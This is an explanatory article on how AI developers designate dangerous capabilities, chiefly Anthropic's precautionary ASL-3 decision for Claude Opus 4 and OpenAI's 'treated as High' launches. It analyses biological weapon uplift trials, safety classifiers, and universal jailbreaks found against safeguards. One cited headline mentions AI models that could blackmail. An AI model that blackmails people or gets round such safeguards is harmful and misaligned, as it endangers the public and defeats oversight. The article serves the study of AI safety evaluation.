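# Precautionary and confirmed designations of dangerous AI capability

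## How a dangerous capability designation is made

When an AI company announces that one of its models has reached a dangerous level of capability, it may have found the dangerous ability, or it may only have been unable to rule it out. These announcements are based on written policies that leading developers have published since 2023, when Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, issued the first version of its own. In its policy, a company identifies a few ways a very capable model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. For each, it sets a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would call for stronger protection if a model had it. A designation is the developer's public statement of where a model stands relative to a threshold. Safeguards are the protections that follow,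 such as filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may use the model, and security against theft of the model.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a notice of 7 August, reports that internal tests and expert assessments led the company to conclude that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the assessment was preliminary and OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical, the higher of its two danger levels, but it had already paused work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. This is a precautionary designation, because the developer acts when it cannot rule out that the model meets the threshold, without claiming that it does. In a confirmed designation,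 the developer states, based on evidence, that the model meets the threshold.

### From threat model to safeguards

Developers start from a threat model, an account of who could do what harm with a model's help and by which steps. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the threat model for biology is that a model's help to novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, leads to more frequent terror attacks with known biological or chemical agents. A model therefore reaches the capability threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating such an agent, compared with the tools available in 2021. The threshold is based on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it, so a model that recites a textbook gives little uplift to someone who already owns the book.

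Developers can't directly test whether a model would enable a novice to make a weapon, since the full test would be a novice making one, so they use proxy tests. OpenAI's biology questions cover five stages, from the idea for an attack to the release of the agent, and include troubleshooting laboratory work. Automated tests come first. For each one, OpenAI sets a score in advance, called an indicative threshold, that signals that the model may have reached the capability threshold, which is defined by what the model can do in the world. Slower studies can follow, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model or volunteers work in a real laboratory. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, considers the results along with any other information it has and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

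The designation then triggers the safeguards. At the High level, OpenAI must have them in place before release. At the Critical level, it must also have them in place during development, and the 2025 text requires it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

Companies set thresholds by capability, although their aim is to prevent harm. They could instead limit the risk itself, as American aviation does: failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) find such limits more principled but think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base decisions on. They advise companies to use a risk limit when setting capability thresholds and then to decide mainly by capability. Companies have mostly skipped the first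 step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without a risk figure behind them, thresholds depend on words like "meaningful" and "significantly". A developer can then be unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, either because the tests are weak or because the threshold is vague.

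### The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1), help with novel ones (CB-2), misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each, Anthropic states what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it does not promise to do alone. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report that discusses whether it believes it has crossed any threshold.

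The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical threshold for each. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the policy the foundation of its approach. By August the company was rewriting it as its models approached or crossed the existing thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

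Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its policy the Frontier Safety Framework and its thresholds critical capability levels. It also uses alert thresholds, which are test scores that indicate a model may be near or at a critical capability level. A report that a model has reached an alert threshold therefore does not establish whether the model has the capability.

### Ruling out and ruling in

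A rule-out evaluation tests for something a dangerous model would have to be able to do. If the model fails, that supports the claim that it is below the threshold. A rule-in evaluation is harder, and a model that passes it gives the developer reason to claim that it is above the threshold. The term "failed rule-out" can be confusing, because it means that the model did well and the developer could not rule out the danger.

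Suppose a company writes a hundred questions about laboratory work that goes wrong. It believes a model able to coach a novice through making a pathogen would answer at least half of them correctly, so a score below 50% means the model has not reached the threshold. It also believes only a model with real practical skill could score above 80%, so a score above that means the model has reached it. A model that scores 65% falls between these cutoffs, so the test doesn't settle whether it has reached the threshold.

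The company can no longer argue that the model is too incapable to be dangerous, but it has not learned that the model is dangerous either. A model must get at least half the questions right to have the dangerous ability, but plenty of models could do so by having read a great many protocols. A score of 65% is therefore not enough to conclude that the model can coach a novice.

Some made-up probabilities show how little the company has learned. Say its staff put the chance that the model meets the threshold at 20% before the test. Of models that do meet it, 2% score below the lower cut-off, 48% between the two and 50% above the upper one; of models that do not, the shares are 55%, 43% and 2%. By Bayes' rule, a score under 50% would have cut the 20% to about 1%, and a score over 80% would have raised it to about 86%. For a score in between, the sum is

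0.20 × 0.48 / (0.20 × 0.48 + 0.80 × 0.43) ≈ 0.22.

The staff therefore raise their estimate from 20% to 22%. That is still far too high to dismiss when the harm could be a pandemic, so a developer may turn on the safeguards anyway.

Results that are too high to rule a capability out and too low to rule it in make up the middle zone. The evidence that could rule a capability in usually comes from different and much slower studies than the evidence that could rule it out, so this zone is usually more than the gap between two cut-offs on one test. In a February 2026 post explaining the rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to argue that the risk was high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial,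 but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are out before they end. This is Anthropic's own account, and a company has reasons to prefer "ambiguous" to "dangerous". Even without relying on that account, though, any study that takes longer than the gap between models will describe a superseded model.

The zone also widens at its lower end, because users may later find prompts and tools that draw out more of a model's abilities. For this reason, OpenAI treats the result of any one-off attempt to draw them out as a lower bound. In the invented test, a model at 48% might reach 55% a few months later, so a careful developer would want its lower cut-off somewhat below 50%. It is hard to say how far below. Anthropic's first policy asked for a sixfold buffer in scale between the tested model and the threshold, but the company dropped the figure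 in October 2024 because evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise one. The problem also affects subjects other than biology. In a policy update of 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

When a developer can neither confirm nor rule out a dangerous capability, the safeguards it must apply depend on where its policy puts the burden of proof. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in May 2025, allowed a model to be released with ordinary safeguards only if the company could make an affirmative case that the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, the company had to apply stronger safeguards, even if it had not found that the model crossed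 a threshold. For this reason, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 Standard, its stricter set of protections, to Claude Opus 4 that same month.

OpenAI's 2025 text lists steps the Safety Advisory Group can take after reading the results, including determining that the model crossed the threshold, determining that it did not, and recommending further research. The list is not exhaustive, and OpenAI says elsewhere that it will start work on safeguards if a model appears likely to cross a threshold. But no entry covers a model that the group can't place on either side of the threshold and wants to apply safeguards to anyway. OpenAI later used the wording "treated as High" for this outcome.

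### What one word can stand for

A designation can state what the model can do, how sure the developer is of that, and which safeguards now apply. For three models that took the invented test, the answers come out like this:

| Score | What the model can do | How sure the developer is | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Less than the threshold describes | Fairly sure | Ordinary |
| 65% | Unknown | Unsure either way | Stronger |
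| 85% | What the threshold describes | Fairly sure | Stronger |

The models at 65% and 85% have the same safeguards but different abilities. If a company names its levels after the safeguards, both models will get the same name, and a reader who thinks the name describes ability will conclude that both can help make a weapon.

The companies' own terms make it easy to mistake a safeguard level for a finding about capability. In OpenAI's policy, "High" is both a level of capability and the standard that safeguards and security controls must meet, so the word alone could mean either. Anthropic's "ASL", short for AI Safety Level, covered both models and safeguards until October 2024, when the company restricted it to safeguards. Since February 2026 the company has used the term only for the protections it maintains on existing models. Somebody who learned the term in 2023 could still read "ASL-3"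 as a judgment about what a model can do. Phrases such as "precautionary", "treated as" and "cannot rule out" add the information about certainty that these labels leave out.

A developer that keeps ability, certainty and safeguards apart still has to say what it is designating, because "met the threshold" could describe a single model or the direction of the company's research. Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic can count its threshold for automated AI research as met if it observes *or expects* a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article by Zinner (2026), quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which the company declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. One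 day earlier, in the technical report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had placed that model below the threshold and called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the report is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

### Designation inflation

Designation inflation happens when a danger label loses meaning as developers apply it more often or on weaker evidence. The middle zone makes this a current concern. If models keep landing there and developers keep responding with the label for the level above, every new model will soon carry the label, and regulators will have no reason to look more closely at the one model that really can help make a weapon.

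One might expect a label recording certainty to limit the damage from weak cases. If a developer labels those cases "precautionary", then "confirmed" keeps its force, and the developer can act early without claiming more than it knows. It can also change the label when better evidence arrives.

The precautionary tag could instead make designations easy to issue and vague. A developer needs much less evidence to say "we cannot rule it out" than to say "we found it", and it takes on no obvious duty to find out. The required safeguards can also be a small burden, at least at the lower levels. Anthropic reported that it had put the ASL-3 Standard in place at reasonable cost, and the next model can mostly reuse it. OpenAI's Critical level is more demanding because it requires the developer to halt development. The tag may also weaken the warning for everyone else. Anthropic had hoped that models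 reaching its thresholds would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but it wrote in February 2026 that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case". That could be a fault of the tag or the right response to weak evidence.

The two expectations differ on what happens to precautionary designations later. If tags work as their defenders hope, developers are likely to revisit these designations and confirm or withdraw them on evidence that outsiders can examine. If tags mainly make a label easier to apply, precautionary designations are likely to pile up, with few ever confirmed or withdrawn, and developers are likely to become less and less able to explain how one differs from another.

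## Claude Opus 4: safeguards switched on without a finding

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and the more capable Claude Opus 4. Sonnet 4 received the ASL-2 Standard, the company's ordinary safeguards. Opus 4 received the stronger ASL-3 Standard, which Anthropic had never before applied to a released model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical report for both models, calls the use of ASL-3 a "precautionary, provisional action". Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold for the stronger safeguards, but it could not clearly rule that out.

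A model reaches the threshold if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and to use it. Anthropic's policy is to compare what these people could do with full access to the model with what they could do using the online resources of 2023, assuming that they have money and up to a year. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice. Its own tests of Opus 4 covered only biology. For chemical weapons it relied on analysis by government AI institutes in Britain and the United States, and for nuclear and radiological weapons it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level findings.

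The new safeguards were narrow too. In its announcement, Anthropic describes classifiers, separate AI systems that read prompts and answers as they appear and block a small class of information about weapons. It also pays people who report a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats the protections. More than 100 security controls guard the model against theft, including a limit on how fast data can leave the company's servers, which would slow a thief copying the model's very large files.

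Anthropic had planned this since the launch of its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had judged Sonnet 3.7 to be sufficiently far below the threshold but expected a later model to come near it soon. It therefore decided to protect its next most advanced model more strongly even if it had not yet found this necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before the policy might require them, and it wanted to start finding their faults early. Neither reason depends on what Opus 4 can do, so the word "precautionary" gives little idea of how worrying the model's test results were.

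### The planning trial

The test closest to the wording of the threshold was a trial with human volunteers. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric of the key steps. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, though every participant made critical errors. Anthropic calculated uplift as the ratio of each assisted score to the control score, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. In an earlier round, the uplift for Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53 after Deloitte updated the rubric.

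Anthropic compared these figures with two limits from its own threat analysis. An uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below the lower limit, but Anthropic concluded that it was too close to that limit to rule the danger out.

The arithmetic is on Anthropic's side here. It gives the control score as 25% plus or minus 13 points and the Opus 4 score as 63% plus or minus 13. If the true averages lay at the ends of those ranges, the uplift could be as low as

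(63 − 13) / (25 + 13) = 50 / 38 ≈ 1.3

or as high as

(63 + 13) / (25 − 13) = 76 / 12 ≈ 6.3.

The result could then be anywhere from barely useful to well past the point of significant risk. The ends of this range assume that both averages were wrong by the full margin in opposite directions, which is unlikely, so the range is not a confidence interval. Anthropic doesn't say beside the scores what the 13 points measure. If they are standard errors, the uplift within one standard error of the result runs from about 1.4 to 4.4. If they describe the spread among individual participants, the averages are more precise, and with nine people in a group the same range is about 2.1 to 3.0. Even then, the limit of 2.8 lies within one standard error of the result, so a trial of this size could not show with confidence that Opus 4 was below it.

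The upper limit may have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, that because the controls scored 25%, an uplift of 5 times would require a score of 125%. Anthropic gave an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Ho and Berg guess that this means the gain divided by the assisted score, which would make it the same condition, because (5 − 1) / 5 = 0.8. If it means the plain difference between the scores, it would require 105%. Anthropic has not published the rubric, so outsiders can't tell whether scores can exceed 100%. If they can't, the highest possible uplift was 4 times, and the trial could have cleared Opus 4 or left the matter open but could not have shown significant additional risk.

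That matters because Anthropic says in the same document that rule-in evaluations typically involve human uplift trials. This was its human uplift trial for Opus 4, and it may have been able to provide evidence in only one direction. It also tested the writing of plans, and Anthropic considers such trials substantially weaker than real-world evidence because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and the persistence of an actual attacker. Anthropic kept similar limits anyway, to be conservative.

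### The other biology tests

Anthropic ran six other sets of tests against this threshold. It developed two long virology tasks with Deloitte and the biosecurity groups SecureBio and Signature Science. In these, the model had to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols for acquiring a pathogen, and it succeeded only if it got every part right. Scores from 50% to 80% fell in an explicit middle zone that called for more evaluation.

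On the first task Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the rule-in line. Anthropic wrote that this raised its level of concern, but it did not conclude that Opus 4 had the capability. One good reason not to is that Anthropic scored the task by taking the best of five attempts. This is sensible for ruling a capability out, since a model that fails five times probably can't do the task, but it is a poor basis for ruling one in, because an attacker with five different protocols would not know which was right. Anthropic makes the same argument about another test, a set of unusual biology questions, where it preferred the average score to the best one. Anthropic also says a rule-in evaluation requires consistent, reliable performance, and Opus 4 scored 0.72 on the second virology task.

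The Virology Capabilities Test, by SecureBio, consists of questions with images about laboratory problems. In the version Anthropic used, a model gets a question right only by choosing all the correct statements and no wrong ones. Anthropic set the cut-off at the human expert average of 22.1%. Opus 4 beat it, but so had Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released with ordinary safeguards, so Anthropic set the test aside as saturated. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake. The best score by any model at the time was 43.8%, for OpenAI's o3, so the test could still separate stronger models from weaker ones even though all of them had outscored the experts.

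Other results suggested less danger. Deloitte wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic's threshold for concern was a model matching or beating experts on 27 of them. Opus 4 beat them on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7, although Anthropic considers the human grading unreliable. Another test asked models to design DNA that would both assemble into a virus and evade screening by DNA sellers. The models managed one or the other but never both. Anthropic considered four parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions, relevant. Opus 4 reached human level on three and fell far short on the fourth, which asks about figures.

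Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days trying to get dangerous help out of the models, in a test with no pass mark. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, while Sonnet 4 had improved somewhat but not enough to increase harm. They also said both models made errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

| Test | Anthropic's cut-offs | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
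|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 times acceptable; 5 times or more significant risk | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% out; above 80% in | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | Below 50% out; above 80% in | 63.5% | 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1%, the expert average | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| DNA screening | One complete design that escapes screening | Not reached | Not reached |
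| LAB-Bench | Human level on all four parts | Not reached | Reached on three |

### Why Sonnet 4 was different

By these cut-offs, the two models' scores fell in the same zone on every test except the first virology task, where Opus 4 scored above the rule-in line and Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone. Yet Anthropic announced that it had ruled out the threshold for Sonnet 4 but could not rule it out for Opus 4.

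Anthropic's handling of the virology tasks is the weak point. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635, both in the middle zone. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold". That is true, but it is the wrong test, because the policy calls for evidence that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic could have cleared Opus 4 on the second task by the same test. Its report on the safeguards made the stronger claim that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach" the thresholds of concern.

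A defender of the decision would say that a middle score calls for more evaluation, and that Anthropic did it. The Deloitte specialists found Sonnet 4 about as capable as Sonnet 3.7 and clearly behind Opus 4, and several outside testers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Sonnet 4's uplift in the planning trial was 1.70 times, also close to Sonnet 3.7's. This is a reasonable case that Sonnet 4 resembled a model Anthropic had already cleared.

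But the planning trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic says was probably less capable than the released version. Anthropic planned further tests and did not expect them to change the outcome. If the plus or minus 11 points on Sonnet 4's score is a standard error, the range around its uplift also extends above 2.8 times.

Anthropic said it cleared Sonnet 4 because the model had "not improved enough" over Sonnet 3.7. That check compares a model with its predecessor, not with the threshold, so successive models could each pass it and eventually cross the threshold. Anthropic warned of this danger elsewhere in the same document, writing that a test of creative biology could have a "frog-boiling effect", with small changes hiding the crossing of an important threshold.

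Anthropic never called its clearance of Sonnet 4 "precautionary", so a reader would take it as a firmer finding than the decision to apply safeguards to Opus 4. The published scores give more support to the Opus 4 decision, so the Sonnet 4 clearance needed more defending.

### Epoch AI's review

In June 2025, Ho and Berg examined whether the biological risk tests of eight AI developers measure what they are meant to measure. They found no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in applying its stronger safeguards.

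The two judgments are consistent because, as Ho and Berg argue, a good score on a question set is highly ambiguous. Models had rapidly reached or passed human experts on most public question sets, so the scores were no longer reassuring. They didn't prove a dangerous capability either, because the sets leave out most of what makes laboratory work hard.

Skeptics of the concern raise two objections that the tests don't fully address. They say that making a weapon takes manual skill, which people learn by doing, and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive to assemble and hard to acquire without attracting notice. Ho and Berg reply that virology specialists don't seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories. They accept that only physical trials could address these doubts, and think even those might not settle them.

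Ho and Berg are more critical of how little Anthropic and its competitors disclose. Anthropic published more than the others, with ten kinds of biological test for Opus 4 against four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and it was the only one to state clear cut-offs for some individual tests. But readers still can't tell where the limits of 2.8 and 5 times came from. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a rubric for planning an attack is useful to an attacker, but that does not explain leaving out the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg also note that companies have an incentive to under-test or under-report, since a worrying result brings extra work and cost, and they would put more trust in tests by outside bodies.

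Anthropic acted against that incentive with Opus 4, which makes the decision somewhat more credible. With Sonnet 4, its reading of the ambiguous scores matched the incentive. The review's reasoning, that nobody could confidently exclude the risk, would have supported stronger safeguards for Sonnet 4 as well, and would also apply to other companies' models. Ho and Berg thought o4-mini was broadly as capable as Opus 4, and nobody outside OpenAI could say how it would do in Anthropic's planning trial. OpenAI first made a comparable designation two months later, when it began to treat a model as High.

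### Required or chosen

Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about whether it had to apply the ASL-3 Standard. Its May 2025 policy required the company to show that a model had not surpassed a threshold, and had no separate category for a model whose status was unknown. If Anthropic could not show this, it "will act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. The company expected to need this rule. In a footnote, it anticipated a possibly long period in which it could not show that models were close to a threshold but also could not rule out the risk.

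Under that text, Anthropic had to apply the ASL-3 Standard to Opus 4 as soon as it failed to rule the threshold out. This fits the system card, whose chapter on the tests opens by listing the ASL-3 Standard as "required" for Opus 4. But in the safeguards report published alongside the system card, Anthropic says it had "not determined whether the ASL-3 Standard is required". The announcement contains both positions. Anthropic first explains that it must apply the higher standard when it has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. A few lines later, it says the policy "allows" its decision as a way to err on the side of caution.

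Most of this makes sense if "required" has two meanings. The policy required the safeguards because Anthropic had not made its case. It was still unknown whether the model's abilities required them because ordinary safeguards would have been too weak. Even then, the word "allows" doesn't fit. It would fit if Anthropic thought its assessment was unfinished and was volunteering the safeguards in the meantime, which is how the report on the safeguards reads. But the policy provides for releasing a model in the meantime only under the stronger standard.

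The difference matters most for how the safeguards could be removed. If they were compulsory, Anthropic could remove them only by showing that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold, whereas if they were voluntary, it could remove them whenever it liked. The announcement sets an intermediate condition, under which Anthropic "may remove or adjust" the protections if it concludes that Opus 4 has not surpassed the threshold. A model just below the threshold would meet that condition but not the policy's requirement that it be sufficiently far below.

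### The promise to remove the safeguards

Anthropic repeated in each of its documents that the measure might be temporary, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME the same (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). Calling the measure "provisional" as well as "precautionary" committed the company, at least loosely, to continue testing and to decide based on the results whether to keep the measure.

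Anthropic said that it "may" remove the safeguards, but it set no date for a decision and did not specify which result would be enough to remove them. It had little of the laboratory evidence it needed. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), posted on 5 September, describes a 2024 pilot study in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude gave no measurable advantage. However, both groups did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than many had suggested. The study was too small and its procedures too simple to support much of a conclusion either way. Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

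When that post was published, three and a half months after the release, the safeguards were still on, still described as "precautionary", and applied only to the Opus 4 family. Anthropic had neither confirmed nor withdrawn the designation. It later moved from ruling out that its models had crossed capability thresholds to judging the risk they posed.

Anthropic had some reason not to hurry to settle whether Opus 4 was dangerous, because the answer had little practical value to the company. Confirming the danger would not have changed the safeguards, which were already in place, and clearing the model would have allowed Anthropic to relax protections on a model it expected to replace soon with a stronger one. Outsiders had more use for an answer, since they were trying to learn whether AI systems had begun to make biological weapons easier to build.

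### The promise to define ASL-4

The designation also set off an argument about an older promise. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic had promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The idea was to know what the next level of danger looked like before having to manage the current one. On the day of the release, the AI newsletter Obsolete published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, which argued that Anthropic had now released an ASL-3 model without defining ASL-4.

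An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed what the levels meant. After publication, the company added, correctly, that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. One threshold describes a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program, for instance by designing novel weapons. Obsolete answered that the original promise had been more specific and also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the policy did not contain.

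Anthropic had described the next capability threshold for weapons but not the matching safeguards, which it said it would set out in a future update. Tests for the next level existed, and Anthropic reported three kinds for Opus 4 in the system card, but they were a weak basis for a warning system. The questions on creative biology had no clear pass mark, and neither did the judgment of an outside expert who questioned the models for two days. Only a set of computing tasks had upper and lower bounds, and some of the models' high scores on those tasks came from looking up published answers. Anthropic was still confident that Opus 4 was far from the next level, mainly because it did little better on these tests than Sonnet 3.7.

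Anthropic had withdrawn the promise seven weeks earlier. In the change log for the version of 31 March 2025, it recorded that it would no longer commit to defining tests for one level by the time it developed models of the level below. It explained that thresholds don't come grouped in levels, and it promised to reconsider them at each upgrade. A reader of the newsletter Obsolete pointed this out in a comment. Obsolete also updated its article to acknowledge that a marked-up document on Anthropic's website discussed the change, though the main list of versions did not flag it. Eight days before the release, Anthropic also excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves that the ASL-3 security measures have to stop, which it described as a minor revision.

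When Obsolete's article appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, a commenter asked how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as ASL-3 as a precaution, and whether that distinction meant the company had technically kept its promise. One could argue that it had, because if Anthropic never found that Opus 4 met the threshold, the model never "reached" ASL-3 and the promise never came due.

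It is a bad argument to say that the promise didn't apply because the designation was only precautionary. To its credit, Anthropic doesn't appear to have argued this in the replies that Obsolete printed, which rely on the policy having changed. The promise was meant to ensure that the company could recognize the next level in time. The company needs to do that whether a model has passed the threshold or only might have, which is why Anthropic's policy calls for a check on the next level in both cases. If a company could turn on the safeguards as a precaution without taking on the related commitments, it would always have a reason not to confirm that a model had passed the threshold.

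### How the press reported it

Anthropic's careful wording reached readers in several versions. The local broadcaster NBC DFW kept it almost intact, reporting that the company had acted as a precaution and had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the benchmark. TIME quoted Kaplan's plainest statement of the position, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", and his remark that the company couldn't rule it out. The same article opens with his more alarming remark that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

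Two headlines about Claude Opus 4 left out the uncertainty that their articles reported. The full title of Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* also mentions the creation of biological weapons, though the text quotes Kaplan's caution accurately. Obsolete's subtitle refers to "a model it classified as risky", but the article explains that Anthropic had not definitively determined that the model needed the protections.

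The other mistake was to read "not determined" as "no". TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* said that Opus 4 "hasn't technically passed" the threshold, before adding that Anthropic could not rule it out. Ho and Berg, who had read the test results closely, made the same mistake in a note, writing that Opus 4 was "not literally reaching the relevant standard". Anthropic had not claimed that Opus 4 was either above or below the threshold. These few articles are not a survey, but they include misreadings in both directions.

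## OpenAI models treated as High capability

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. It called the decision precautionary, saying it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, which is its threshold for High capability.

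OpenAI used almost the same words for GPT-5 three weeks later, and for the cybersecurity capability of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Its evidence and reasons differed each time.

### ChatGPT agent's biology results

OpenAI tested the agent on four sets of biology questions, mostly using a version it had trained not to refuse. On 350 questions about failed virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models, although all of them, even the older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it had the best score of any model tested but scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. The third set covered practical know-how that is hard to find in print. Every model beat the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. The fourth set asked for long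 written answers on the five stages of making a weapon. The agent scored above 20% on each stage, as did o3, OpenAI's reasoning model from April 2025, when it could browse the web.

OpenAI published human scores alongside the models' scores but did not say which result would have ruled the capability in or out. Outsiders therefore can't check the decision against the scores, as they can, at least partly, with Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.

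The experts who worked with the agent directly were more impressed. OpenAI asked seven biosafety and biosecurity specialists to spend three to five hours each with the unrestricted version, and they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They saw substantial potential to help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience, but thought a beginner would still need practical skill and judgment. They also thought some of the model's wrong details could set back even a semi-experienced attacker by months. OpenAI's High threshold is about novices, but the clearest evidence of help concerned people with more training. OpenAI also listed help for experts as a second danger and designed its safeguards to cover it.

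### The trial with novices

OpenAI also ran an experiment with people closer to the level of expertise its threshold describes. A vendor recruited contractors with scientific or technical training outside biology. After at least a day of getting used to the agent, each took two 60-minute quizzes of 10 to 15 long-answer questions about producing abrin, a plant toxin, or anthrax. They had search engines and other ordinary resources for both quizzes, but the agent for only one.

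| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals. On anthrax the agent made no visible difference. On abrin the group with the agent scored 5.8 points higher, and the published margins give a rough interval for that gain:

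5.8 ± √(4.3² + 7.9²) ≈ 5.8 ± 9.0,

or anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 15. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations, and its statistical tests gave no sign that the agent's effect was that large. A gain of 15 points would still be a third of the control group's score.

This trial gives little evidence of whether the model meets the threshold, because participants used the agent through its ordinary web interface, with the product's safeguards in place. OpenAI reports it as a test of those safeguards. If the model refused to answer or gave only general advice, low scores would show that the safeguards worked, and the same model without them might have helped a great deal. Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards for its planning trial, so the 2.53-fold uplift it measured for Opus 4 can't be compared with the 1.13-fold uplift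 implied by OpenAI's abrin scores. The hour-long quizzes were also too short to reproduce OpenAI's threat model, in which an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months.

### What OpenAI switched on

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse requests for help with weapons and to give no detailed, usable advice on "dual-use" biology, meaning work that could serve medicine or an attack. Two other AI systems check all of the agent's traffic. The first picks out conversations about biology, and the second checks whether each answer is safe to show. On a deliberately hard set of examples, the second system caught 84% of the dangerous material, and about 65% of what it flagged was dangerous. OpenAI can ban users after automated and human review, and in extreme cases may tell the police. Before launch, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal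 attacks on early versions, and OpenAI patched them all.

OpenAI's framework also calls for security controls against model theft when a model is treated as High capability. OpenAI describes its controls in a short passage about access limits and monitoring, but doesn't explicitly say that they meet its High standard.

### Why the agent and not o3

OpenAI had released o3 three months earlier without the High capability designation. The agent scored similarly to o3 on most of the biology tests, so it is unclear whether the model had changed or OpenAI had begun to require less evidence before applying the designation.

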